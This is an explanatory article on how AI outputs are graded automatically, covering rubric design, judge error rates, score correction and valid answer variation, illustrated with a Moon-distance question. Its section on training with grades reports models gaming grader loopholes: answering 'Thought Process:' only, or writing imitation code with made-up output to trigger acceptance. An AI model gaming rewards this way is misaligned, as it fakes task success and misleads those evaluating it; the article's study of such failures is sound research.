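# How detailed a grading rubric for AI outputs should be: precision against tolerance of valid variation

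## How answers are graded automatically

Automated grading uses software to judge how good an AI model's answer is. Developers use it to compare models and to check that an update has not made a product worse, and some also use the scores as a reward in training. Experts still grade best, but they are slow and expensive, so the grader is usually code or a second language model that applies written criteria. Those criteria need to be exact enough to catch bad answers without rejecting good ones that differ from the expected answer in form or approach.

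### The parts of a grading run

Grading starts with a task, which Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. The model under test produces an answer, and a grader scores it. A grader is anything that assigns a score, such as a string match, a unit test, a person or a language model, which is called a judge in this role. The grader applies a rubric, a written standard made up of one or more criteria. Each criterion is a single requirement, and the grader's decision on it is a verdict. The verdicts combine into a total score. Many tasks also include a reference answer, known to be correct, for comparison.

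The "answer" is less obvious for agents (models that work through many steps using tools). Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the final message will then give the wrong verdict.

An example task is the question "How far is the Moon, and why does the distance vary?" The reference answer is "384,400 km on average; the orbit is elliptical". Here are six possible answers.

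| | Answer | Distance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "384,400 km on average; the orbit is elliptical." | Right | Right |
| B | "About 239,000 miles; the orbit is not a circle." | Right, in miles | Right, in other words |
| C | "Roughly 385,000 km; elliptical orbit." | Right, rounded | Right |
| D | "Between about 363,000 and 405,000 km; elliptical orbit." | Nearest and farthest only | Right |
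| E | "384,400 km, because the Moon is slowly receding." | Right | Wrong |
| F | "About 300,000 km; elliptical orbit." | Wrong, 22% too low | Right |

Answer E contains a true statement, since the Moon recedes by almost 4 cm a year, but this recession cannot explain a change in distance of some 40,000 km within a month. Answer D is harder to grade. The question does not mention an average, so whether D passes depends on whether the criterion mentions one.

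Suppose the rubric has one criterion for the distance and one for the reason. Anthropic describes a binary rule, under which an answer must pass everything, a weighted rule, under which the combined score must reach a threshold, and hybrids. The binary rule fails both E and F. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, use a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight *w* and a value *v*, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

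score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Weights can be negative to penalize errors, and the framework clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the distance has weight 2 and the reason weight 1, E scores 2/3 and F scores 1/3. Adding a criterion with weight −1 for stating a false cause lowers E's score to 1/3, level with F's, even though the verdicts on distance and reason haven't changed.

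### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader makes a false rejection when it fails an answer that meets the criterion, such as failing B because the reference answer is in kilometres. It makes a false acceptance when it passes an answer that does not meet the criterion, such as passing E on the reason because the number looks familiar. In statistical terms, false rejections lower a grader's recall (the share of good answers that it accepts) and false acceptances lower its precision (the share of accepted answers that are good).

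Such errors occur in serious benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, a researcher at Anthropic found a grader that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

Both definitions assume that there is a fact about whether the answer meets the criterion. There may be no such fact for D if the criterion reads "gives the distance", and it would be odd to blame the grader for either verdict. A useful test from Anthropic is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a good task.

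### From string matching to rubrics for each question

The simplest graders compare strings. *SQuAD* (2016), a large reading-comprehension benchmark, used two such measures that later benchmarks widely adopted. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, they got only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The mismatches were mostly due to optional words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

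On the Moon question, exact match passes only A. Word overlap gives partial credit, but it gives more to the wrong answers. C and F both get an F1 of 0.50 because they share the same three words with the reference and differ from it in the number. E gets 0.43, and B, which is correct, comes last with 0.29.

*Inside-Out* (2025) puts the precision of exact match at 100% by definition, which holds as long as the reference answer is right, and identifies recall as its weakness. Looser string rules lose that guarantee. For example, a rule that searches for "384,400" anywhere in the text would pass E. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) says string matching produces both false positives and false negatives, and gives the example of a model writing "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

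Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured how closely string-matching scores agree with human judgments. They labelled 1,288 answers from eight models by hand and computed the correlation between those labels and each grader's scores. Exact match reached 0.22 and F1 reached 0.40. A language model judge, given the reference answer, reached between 0.65 and 0.85 depending on the model. For one of the eight models, the exact-match correlation could not be computed because none of its answers matched exactly. A typical miss is an answer of "93.5%" where the reference has "93.5". Two of the researchers did the labelling, and only one person labelled each answer, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

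The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported that strong models agreed with human preferences between chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two of the verdicts. But when a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the judge marked 56 of the answers wrong, and 15 of those 56 rejections were mistaken.

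SimpleQA's judge had particular trouble grading numbers because its prompt required them to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced that rule with an explicit range in each numerical reference answer, roughly 5% either way for very large quantities. On the Moon question, C would fail under the old rule. With a 5% range, about 365,000 to 404,000 km, C passes and F fails. Both of D's figures fall just outside that range, although their midpoint is almost exactly the average distance.

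These methods work for questions with one short answer. A reply to a worried patient has no single correct wording, and often no single correct content, so designers began to write a separate rubric for each question. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cite HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue. ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch used in their experiments, averages 14.3 criteria per question, weighted from 1 for a nice extra to 3 for a core finding. Expert labour on this scale is expensive, which Chen and colleagues see as the direct reason researchers now have language models draft rubrics too.

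### Kinds of rubric

The term "rubric" comes from schools. Brookhart (2013), in *How to Create and Use Rubrics for Formative Assessment and Grading*, defines a rubric as a coherent set of criteria with descriptions of what work looks like at each level of quality. AI researchers use the word more loosely, and many of their rubrics are lists of yes/no requirements that a teacher would call checklists. Brookhart would not use a rubric for the first half of the Moon question, because she holds that questions with one clear answer are best marked right or wrong.

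Brookhart's distinction between holistic and analytic rubrics has carried over to automatic grading. A holistic rubric applies all the criteria at once and yields a single overall judgement, while an analytic rubric yields a separate judgement on each criterion. Holistic grading is quicker, but analytic grading shows what needs attention, and Brookhart prefers it for most classroom purposes. Chen and colleagues add a third type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a minimal yes/no proposition.

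Rubrics can also be general or task-specific. A general rubric fits a whole family of tasks. For example, "Explanation of reasoning is clear and supported with appropriate details" would work for the Moon question and many others. A task-specific rubric contains the answer, as in "names the elliptical orbit as the reason". Brookhart favours general rubrics, partly because teachers can show them to students without giving the answers away, and partly because they leave room for different paths to success. The first reason mostly doesn't apply when the model being tested never receives the rubric, but the second applies to models as much as to students.

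*RubricRAG* (2026), however, reports that several Qwen models used as judges were better at picking good responses over bad ones when given question-specific rubrics than when given general rubrics or none. The test used a subset of HealthBench questions. Question-specific rubrics presumably help when they supply medical knowledge that the judge model lacks.

### Three meanings of granularity

People who call a rubric "granular" may be referring to any of three properties. The first is specificity, which is how narrowly a criterion describes what satisfies it. For the distance to the Moon, "gives an accurate distance" is vague, "gives an average distance within 5% of 384,400 km" is narrower, and "states 384,400 km" is the narrowest. The second is the number of criteria. A rubric may have a single criterion for the whole answer or separate criteria for the distance and the reason. Splitting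 an overall judgement this way is called decomposition. The third is the number of score levels, or possible marks on a criterion, such as pass/fail or 1 to 5.

The number of criteria in a rubric and the specificity of each criterion can vary independently. A rubric can have one extremely specific criterion or ten vague ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore gives rubric writers one rule for splitting criteria and another for making them specific. Under the splitting rule, a criterion that George Washington was the first US president and served two terms becomes two criteria. Under the specificity rule, "the response must be accurate" is unacceptable, however many other criteria the rubric contains.

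*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when models should not use stored memories about a user, treats the number of score levels as a separate design choice. It tested scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judges, and the 5-point scale gave the most consistent scores. It used only three levels where the outcomes were failure, partial success and success. The sample was very small, and the test measured how well the judges agreed with each other, not how closely their verdicts matched people's.

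Experiments often change several of these properties together. Moving from a holistic rubric to an atomic one, for example, increases the number of criteria and usually reduces the number of score levels. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses InfoBench, a dataset that pairs a 1-to-5 overall rating under a general rubric with yes/no questions specific to each instruction. The two formats differ in specificity, number of criteria and score levels, so a gap between their results is not enough on its own to tell which property caused it.

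### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of people. The simplest measure is percent agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the number of identical verdicts divided by the number of answers. If a person passes Moon answers A to D and fails E and F, while exact match passes only A, they agree on three of the six answers (A, E and F), or 50%.

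Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two graders for chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader passes answers overall. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In the Moon case, chance agreement is 39%, so kappa is only 0.18. The correction matters most when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. If people pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything has 90% agreement and a kappa of 0. Rao and Callison-Burch found 78.5% raw agreement between two judges on ResearcherBench and a kappa of 0.53. For scales with several ordered levels, weighted kappa penalizes graders less when their ratings are close than when they are far apart.

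Macro F1 applies the F1 formula to verdicts instead of words. It averages the F1 for "pass" and the F1 for "fail" with equal weight, so a grader cannot score well by ignoring the rarer verdict. For exact match on the Moon answers, the two values are 0.40 and 0.57, which average to 0.49.

Rank correlation measures whether two graders put the answers in the same order, regardless of the marks they give. If a judge always awards one point less than a person, their scores never match exactly, but their rank correlation is perfect. The common versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Huynh and colleagues chose tau over kappa because judges often bunch or shift their scores relative to people's.

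The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores. It is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from differences between graders or noise. Its stricter form falls when one grader is consistently harsher. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers use it when there are more than two graders or when some verdicts are missing, and it works for yes/no verdicts, ordered levels and numerical scores.

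## What false rejections and false acceptances do to a score

A benchmark score is usually the share of answers that the grader passes, so false rejections lower it and false acceptances raise it. The two partly cancel, but the balance depends on how good the model is.

### The observed pass rate

Let *s* be the true pass rate, the share of a model's answers that really meet the criterion. Let *r* be the false rejection rate, the share of good answers that the grader fails, and *a* the false acceptance rate, the share of bad answers that it passes. The grader passes 1 − *r* of the good answers and *a* of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate *p* is

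p = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Suppose the grader rejects 10% of good answers (*r*) and accepts 5% of bad ones (*a*). If a model's true pass rate is 60%, then out of 100 answers the grader passes 54 of the 60 good ones and 2 of the 40 bad ones, and the score is 56%. A model with a true rate of 90% scores 81.5%, and one with a true rate of 10% scores 13.5%.

False rejections lower the strongest model's score the most because it has the most good answers to reject. Each extra percentage point of false rejection lowers a model's score by *s* points, and each extra point of false acceptance raises it by 1 − *s*. At a true rate of 90%, the loss is 0.9 points and the gain is 0.1, and at 10% these figures are reversed. The two errors balance when *s* = *a*/(*r* + *a*), which is one third in this example. Scores are too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. *How to Correctly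 Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lenient judge as its example, with *a* at 30% and *r* at 10%, which moves the balance point up to 75%.

Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between models. They multiply every true difference by 1 − *r* − *a*, here 0.85, so the true gap of 30 points between the 60% model and the 90% model becomes 25.5 points. A perfect model would score only 90%, so a benchmark with this grader could still look unsolved after models had solved it.

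*r* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, not the share of rejections that are mistaken. The SimpleQA judge rejected 56 answers, and 15 of those rejections (27%) were mistakes. If the 944 answers it accepted were all correct, *r* is 15/959, or 1.6%.

### Correcting the score

If *r* and *a* are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

s = (p − a)/(1 − r − a)

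For the model that scored 56%, this gives (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language model judges, taking *r* and *a* from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded.

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that *r* and *a* are the same on the calibration set as on the test. It still works if the share of good answers differs between the two sets, whereas several rival methods become biased if, say, the calibration set contains more wrong answers than the test.

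The correction also works only if *r* + *a* is less than 1. At exactly 1, the grader passes good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about quality. Just below 1, the corrected score is very unstable. An error of one point in the observed score becomes 1.2 points in the corrected score when the formula's denominator is 0.85, and five points when it is 0.2. Errors in the estimates of *r* and *a* grow in the same way. Even for their example judge, whose denominator is 0.6, Lee and colleagues need about 200 calibration answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points when the observed score is 30%.

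Someone with 200 human labels could also skip the judge and report the human pass rate on those 200 answers. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge gives a more precise score. If its two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and even then the corrected score is more precise only for models of middling quality. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

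### When the better model scores lower

As long as *r* + *a* is below 1, the better of two models still scores higher on average if *r* and *a* are the same for both. The order can reverse only if *r* or *a* differs between them.

Suppose that *a* is 5% for both models. Model A has a true pass rate of 80%, but it tends to give distances in miles and explain things in its own words, so the grader rejects 15% of its good answers. Model B has a true pass rate of 75% and phrases its answers as the rubric expects, so the grader rejects only 3% of its good answers.

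| | True pass rate | *r* | *a* | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 68% | 1% | 69% |
| Model B | 75% | 3% | 5% | 72.75% | 1.25% | 74% |

A five-point lead has become a five-point deficit. A less uneven grader could also reverse the order, since A falls behind once its false rejection rate passes 8.75%.

Correcting each score with that model's own error rates restores the true scores of 80% for A and 75% for B. Correcting both with the average rates, with *r* at 9%, gives 74.4% for A and 80.2% for B, which is worse than no correction. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, so it widens the gap without changing the order, even when the order is wrong.

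*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind. The judge's value of 1 − *r* − *a*, where *r* and *a* are its false rejection and false acceptance rates, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than guessing. Correcting each model separately left the ranking unsettled, with a confidence interval for Gemma that ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The best method, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled average and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

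Fiedler had warning of this because the labelled answers already showed how differently the judge treated the two models. But on mathematics, where the judge's error rates looked similar and the models were practically tied, Qwen still had a seemingly reliable lead under both the raw scores and the shared correction. A small lead on a judge-graded leaderboard is weak evidence unless someone has checked the judge's error rates for each model separately.

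### What percent agreement hides

Percent agreement doesn't show which kind of error is more common, because disagreement adds the two kinds together. The judge and the humans disagree on a share *sr* + (1 − *s*)*a* of the answers, but the score is distorted by the difference between the two kinds, (1 − *s*)*a* − *sr*.

Suppose a model's true pass rate is 80%. One judge rejects 10% of its good answers and accepts none of the bad ones, so it reports a score of 72%. Another accepts all of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, so it reports 88%. Both agree with people on 92% of answers. Cohen's kappa is 0.78 for the first judge and 0.71 for the second, but neither kappa nor the agreement rate shows whether a judge's score is too high or too low.

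Experiments with judge prompts show the same thing. In one classification task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8% across three prompts of increasing detail, but the mix of errors changed. The basic prompt produced about 330 lenient errors and 76 harsh ones (81.3% lenient). The longest produced about 249 lenient errors and 226 harsh ones (52.4% lenient), tripling the harsh errors while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point.

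A report on a judge should therefore give *r* and *a* separately. The purpose of the grades determines which one deserves more effort.

### Ranking models and screening for harm

For ranking, it matters most that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. A grader that rejects 15% of every model's good answers keeps the order, but one that rejects 15% of one model's and 3% of another's may not. Equal error rates still shrink the gaps between models' scores. If the gaps are 85% of their true size, it takes roughly 40% more questions to detect the same difference. Valid variation matters so much for ranking because models usually differ in their habits of format and phrasing, so a rubric that allows only one form penalizes some models more than others.

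Screening for harmful behaviour is different, because bad answers are rare and missing one can have serious consequences. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and that the judge has *r* at 1% and *a* at 50%. It flags 99 safe replies and 50 harmful ones, and misses the other 50 harmful ones. A stricter judge, with *r* at 5% and *a* at 10%, flags 495 safe replies and misses only 10 harmful ones. If a person reviews everything the judge flags, they have to read 585 replies with the stricter judge instead of 149, which is probably worthwhile if the harm is serious. The stricter judge would still score lower on percent agreement, at 95% against 98.5%.

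In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking an AI agent that handled customers' transactions recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns that people had found. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23. The correction formula cannot fix this, because when the judge reports no defects, the corrected estimate is zero or negative, whatever the error rates are. Human reviewers who read only flagged cases would have missed all 23, so a screening system also needs people to read a sample of the cases the judge has passed.

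### Training a model on the grades

Grading errors distort a measurement, and when the grades serve as rewards in training, the model also learns from those errors. A common method samples several answers to each question, grades them, and makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored above the group's average.

On average, a good answer earns a reward of 1 − *r* and a bad one earns *a*. The difference, 1 − *r* − *a*, is the denominator of the correction formula, and statisticians call it Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that, if the errors are random, the model improves when the index is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is below zero. In their idealized analysis, noise that leaves the index above zero slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. When they trained a small model to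 write Python with deliberately noisy rewards, the switch from improving to getting worse came at zero, as predicted.

Real training runs are finite, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two of Rad and colleagues' runs with an index of 0.3. The model reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, against 20.8% with clean rewards. In another experiment the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30%. Qwen's tolerance may be misleading, since a related Qwen model improved by 21 points on the same benchmark when its rewards were completely random, possibly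 because its earlier training data included the questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

#### False rejections slow learning

Checkers that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models regrade 226,000 answers that one widely used checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. The main cause of the false rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

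Again, 38.5% is a share of rejections, not *r*. The researchers had sampled four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, so if most of the remaining answers were correct, *r* was probably nearer 10%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar figure, 10.4%, for a rule checker that made no false acceptances on another set of mathematics problems.

A false rejection rate of 10% does the most damage on hard questions. If only one answer in a group of eight is right and the checker rejects it, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language models.

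TinyV itself is a small language model that rechecks every answer the checker rejects. It made training about 6% slower and raised average scores on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one Qwen model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. For the first model, nearly all of the gain came from a ten-point rise on a benchmark that the researchers had built from answers that are hard to check. The average on the other three hardly moved, but the same checker that had caused the problem graded them, so their scores may understate the improvement. Rechecking rejected answers can only lower *r* and raise *a*, and Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* gives no false acceptance rate.

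#### False acceptances can be learned

A grader's errors usually follow a pattern that a model can learn during training, although the mathematical analysis treats them as random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built patterned errors into an otherwise perfect grader for sums with decimals. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the model stopped using the format and then caught up. Patterned false rejections reward a model for avoiding whatever triggers them, and it can often do so while still answering correctly.

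The false acceptances had worse effects. One version of the grader accepted any number close enough to the right one. The model learned to get close, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting almost everything, so there was nothing left to learn from and accuracy stalled. A margin that is harmless in a test can therefore remove the reason to be exact in training. Another version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy stalled at 64%, against 86% with a clean grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model can say "Certainly" and still calculate correctly, but the model that learned to say "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output. The false acceptance rate at the start of training didn't predict whether accuracy would stall or collapse, and even a very low rate could end in collapse.

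Language model judges have loopholes like this without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve an answer containing only a colon or an opening phrase. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the model's answers became just the words "Thought Process:". Judges also tend to accept too much in general. On the problems where the rule checker had an *r* of 10.4% and an *a* of zero, a language model judge had an *r* of 16.2% and an *a* of 33.6%.

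Some false acceptances are fairly harmless, because the model can't learn to produce them. In one study in the survey, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new tasks changed by 0.2. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured where a test suite wrongly accepted answers on each task before training, then compared this with what the training runs rewarded.

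#### Corrupted rubrics

For open-ended tasks, the rubric itself can be wrong even if the judge applies it perfectly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, corrupted rubrics to test how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical dialogues from HealthBench, with a judge's rubric scores as the reward, and tested it on 500 other dialogues with the original rubrics. They used both ordinary training and their own method, RuscaRL, which also shows the model some of the criteria early in training.

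| Rubric used in training | Ordinary training | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Vague or subjective criteria added | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| Inverse: high and low points swapped | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| Negated: plus and minus signs flipped | 4.3 | 8.2 |

The untrained model scored 23.4. With ordinary training, adding vague criteria lowered the score by 8.3 points but preserved about 70% of the improvement, as did deleting half of the rubric. The inverse and negated rubrics left the model far worse than before training. This resembles the threshold at zero in the analysis of random errors, since a model can still learn from a weak signal in the right direction but gets worse when the signal points in the wrong direction. Scores on a multiple-choice medical exam barely changed under any of the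 rubrics, which suggests that the bad ones changed the model's answers to patients more than its medical knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues added the vague criteria to a good rubric, so their experiment was a lenient test and doesn't show what a rubric made only of vague criteria would do. Criteria can also mislead a judge without being sabotaged. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone.

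Zhou and colleagues also compared judges, and a judge's agreement with people was a poor guide to its value in training. Two judges each had a kappa of 0.74 against human experts on 940 criteria, but a model trained with one scored 48.9 and a model trained with the other scored 56.6.

One reason may be that error rates change as the model learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical study that tracked the criteria a weak judge newly credited a model with meeting during training. The share of these credits that were mistaken rose from 39% at first to 65% later. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Values of *r* and *a* measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end, and the safest check is to have people, or a much stronger judge, regrade a sample of the model's latest answers as training goes on.

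## Which differences between answers should not matter

A difference between two answers is valid variation if it has no effect on whether they do what the task asked. The same difference can matter for one task and not for another. Miles are as good as kilometres when someone asks how far away the Moon is, but not when they ask for the distance in kilometres.

A grader should accept any answer that does what the task said, even if the task's designer had something narrower in mind. Anthropic gives the example of a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computing tasks, that asks for a script without saying where to save it. If the tests check only one location, an agent can fail despite following the instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tasks that told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it, so models that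 followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

Valid answers can differ in wording, format, units, numerical precision, names and synonyms, amount of detail, extra content, and method, as long as the method is sound. On some questions, competent people disagree even about the verdict.

### Wording and format

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared exact match with human verdicts and found that most of exact match's false rejections come from differences in phrasing. In a typical case from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the answer contains "September 8, 2010" and the reference has "8 September 2010". *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) cites a 2020 competition in which human annotators rated nearly a third of the non-matching answers as definitely or possibly correct.

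Extra reference answers don't help much if they are all alike. One SQuAD question has three reference answers that differ only in how many words they include around "round trip through all sites in Milan". *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) points out that the answer "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" would still score zero.

Mathematical notation causes similar trouble. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that ran four configurations of widely used checkers on the same rewritten answers, all provably equivalent to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on input it should have handled.

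How many correct answers fixed rules reject depends on the type of answer. In *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can get from textbooks to olympiad problems, fixed rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from a small model. A language model then reread the other 5,981 and judged 1,753 equivalent to the reference, often because they differed only in a rearranged equation or another name for a unit. If those verdicts are right, the rules accepted only 30% of the correct answers. The researchers still use only the rules for training rewards, where false acceptances do more harm, and keep the language model for the leaderboard.

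The problem nearly disappears when the answers are whole numbers. On *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, a language model judge and fixed rules agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 answers to questions with integer answers. The judge was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in the rest. The comparison leaves out the quarter of runs in which the rules couldn't find a final answer, which are probably harder to grade.

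Wording does matter when the task tests knowledge of a specific word. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests for the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb, "ukanusho". A correct description in English would not answer the question. The judges accept differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, but no paraphrases or synonyms.

### Units and numerical precision

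In the Moon example, B's 239,000 miles converts to 384,633 km, which is within 0.1% of the reference answer. The 233 km difference comes from rounding to the nearest thousand miles, so a grader that converts the units also needs to allow for rounding.

C, with "roughly 385,000 km", looks like a rounded version of 384,400, but it may be a different quantity. "Mean distance" has two accepted meanings in astronomy. One is half the long axis of the orbit, which is 384,399 km. The other is the average over time, which is larger because the Moon moves more slowly when it is farther away. If *a* is half the long axis and *e* is the eccentricity, a measure of how elongated the orbit is (0.055 for the Moon), then

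average over time = *a*(1 + *e*²/2)

This gives about 384,980 km, or 385,000 to the nearest thousand. By the second definition, C is more accurate than the reference answer, but a criterion that requires "384,400 km" rejects it.

A margin of 0.5% either side of the reference, from about 382,500 to 386,300 km, covers both definitions and B's rounding. A margin of 5% also includes "about 400,000 km", which is good enough for a child's question but not for planning a spaceflight.

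No single margin suits every quantity. *FormaFin* (2026), a system for checking financial analyses, allows a borrower's "cushion" to differ by 0.5 points and its capacity by 0.5% of current debt, but requires an exact match for "none" and "undetermined". A margin proportional to the cushion would shrink to nothing as the cushion approached zero. Proportional margins are also wrong for counts. The audit that Gupta and Joshi describe found a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. An error of one is harmless in a distance in kilometres, but it makes the answer wrong if the question asks how many solutions an equation has.

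### Names and synonyms

A person or place can have many names, and one remedy is to list them. Si and colleagues looked up each reference answer in a large database and added all the aliases they found, so that "Tim Cook" would match "Timothy Donald Cook". For TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, they used the aliases that came with it. The same model's exact-match score rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 0.7 on SQuAD. The gain was largest on TriviaQA because 93% of its answers are named entities. The researchers read 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and found 145 of the 150 correct. Alias lists don't help with answers that are phrases.

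Accepting aliases doesn't work when the question asks for a particular name. One SQuAD question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname, "the people's club", but the alias list would also accept "Everton F.C." The question of who sang "Tell Me Something Good" is harder to grade. The reference answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the model answered "Rufus", the band Chaka Khan sang in. The researchers couldn't agree on whether that was good enough.

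Lists of accepted answers can also become outdated or omit valid answers. *CFMatch* (2024) cites a 2016 dataset that lists only "Burj Khalifa" as the world's tallest building, though it is also called "Khalifa Tower". *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) argues that longer lists are expensive and bring diminishing returns, and proposes judging whether an answer is equivalent to the reference instead.

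A strict judge relies entirely on its list of accepted answers. Lelièvre and colleagues used three judges from different companies, and all three agreed on 97.0% of the short answers about Swahili. But they would each reject a valid synonym missing from the list, so their agreement doesn't show whether the list is complete. The researchers found gaps when many models gave the same unlisted synonym. Several models giving the same "wrong" answer is an easily checked sign that the list may be incomplete, although the models may also share a mistake.

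### Chained tolerance

Each of these allowances is reasonable alone, but a series of them can add up to a large error. Suppose a grader ignores differences of up to 5% and compares each answer with the last one it accepted. Starting from 384,400 km, it could accept 365,200, then 347,000, 329,700, 313,300 and finally 300,000, which is answer F. After *n* steps with tolerance *t*, the accepted value can fall to (1 − *t*)ⁿ times the reference, so with enough steps the grader could treat any two positive numbers as equivalent. With a tolerance of 1%, it could still reach F in 25 steps.

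Chains easily form by accident. Someone may add accepted answers to the list of references and then apply the margin to every entry, or round a figure, convert it and round it again. Names can form chains too. If "Rufus" and "Chaka Khan" each count as "Rufus and Chaka Khan", a chain treats the band and the singer as the same answer. *CFMatch* can add aliases to both the reference and the model's answer, which allows a match through any name they share. "Georgia" could then link a country to an American state.

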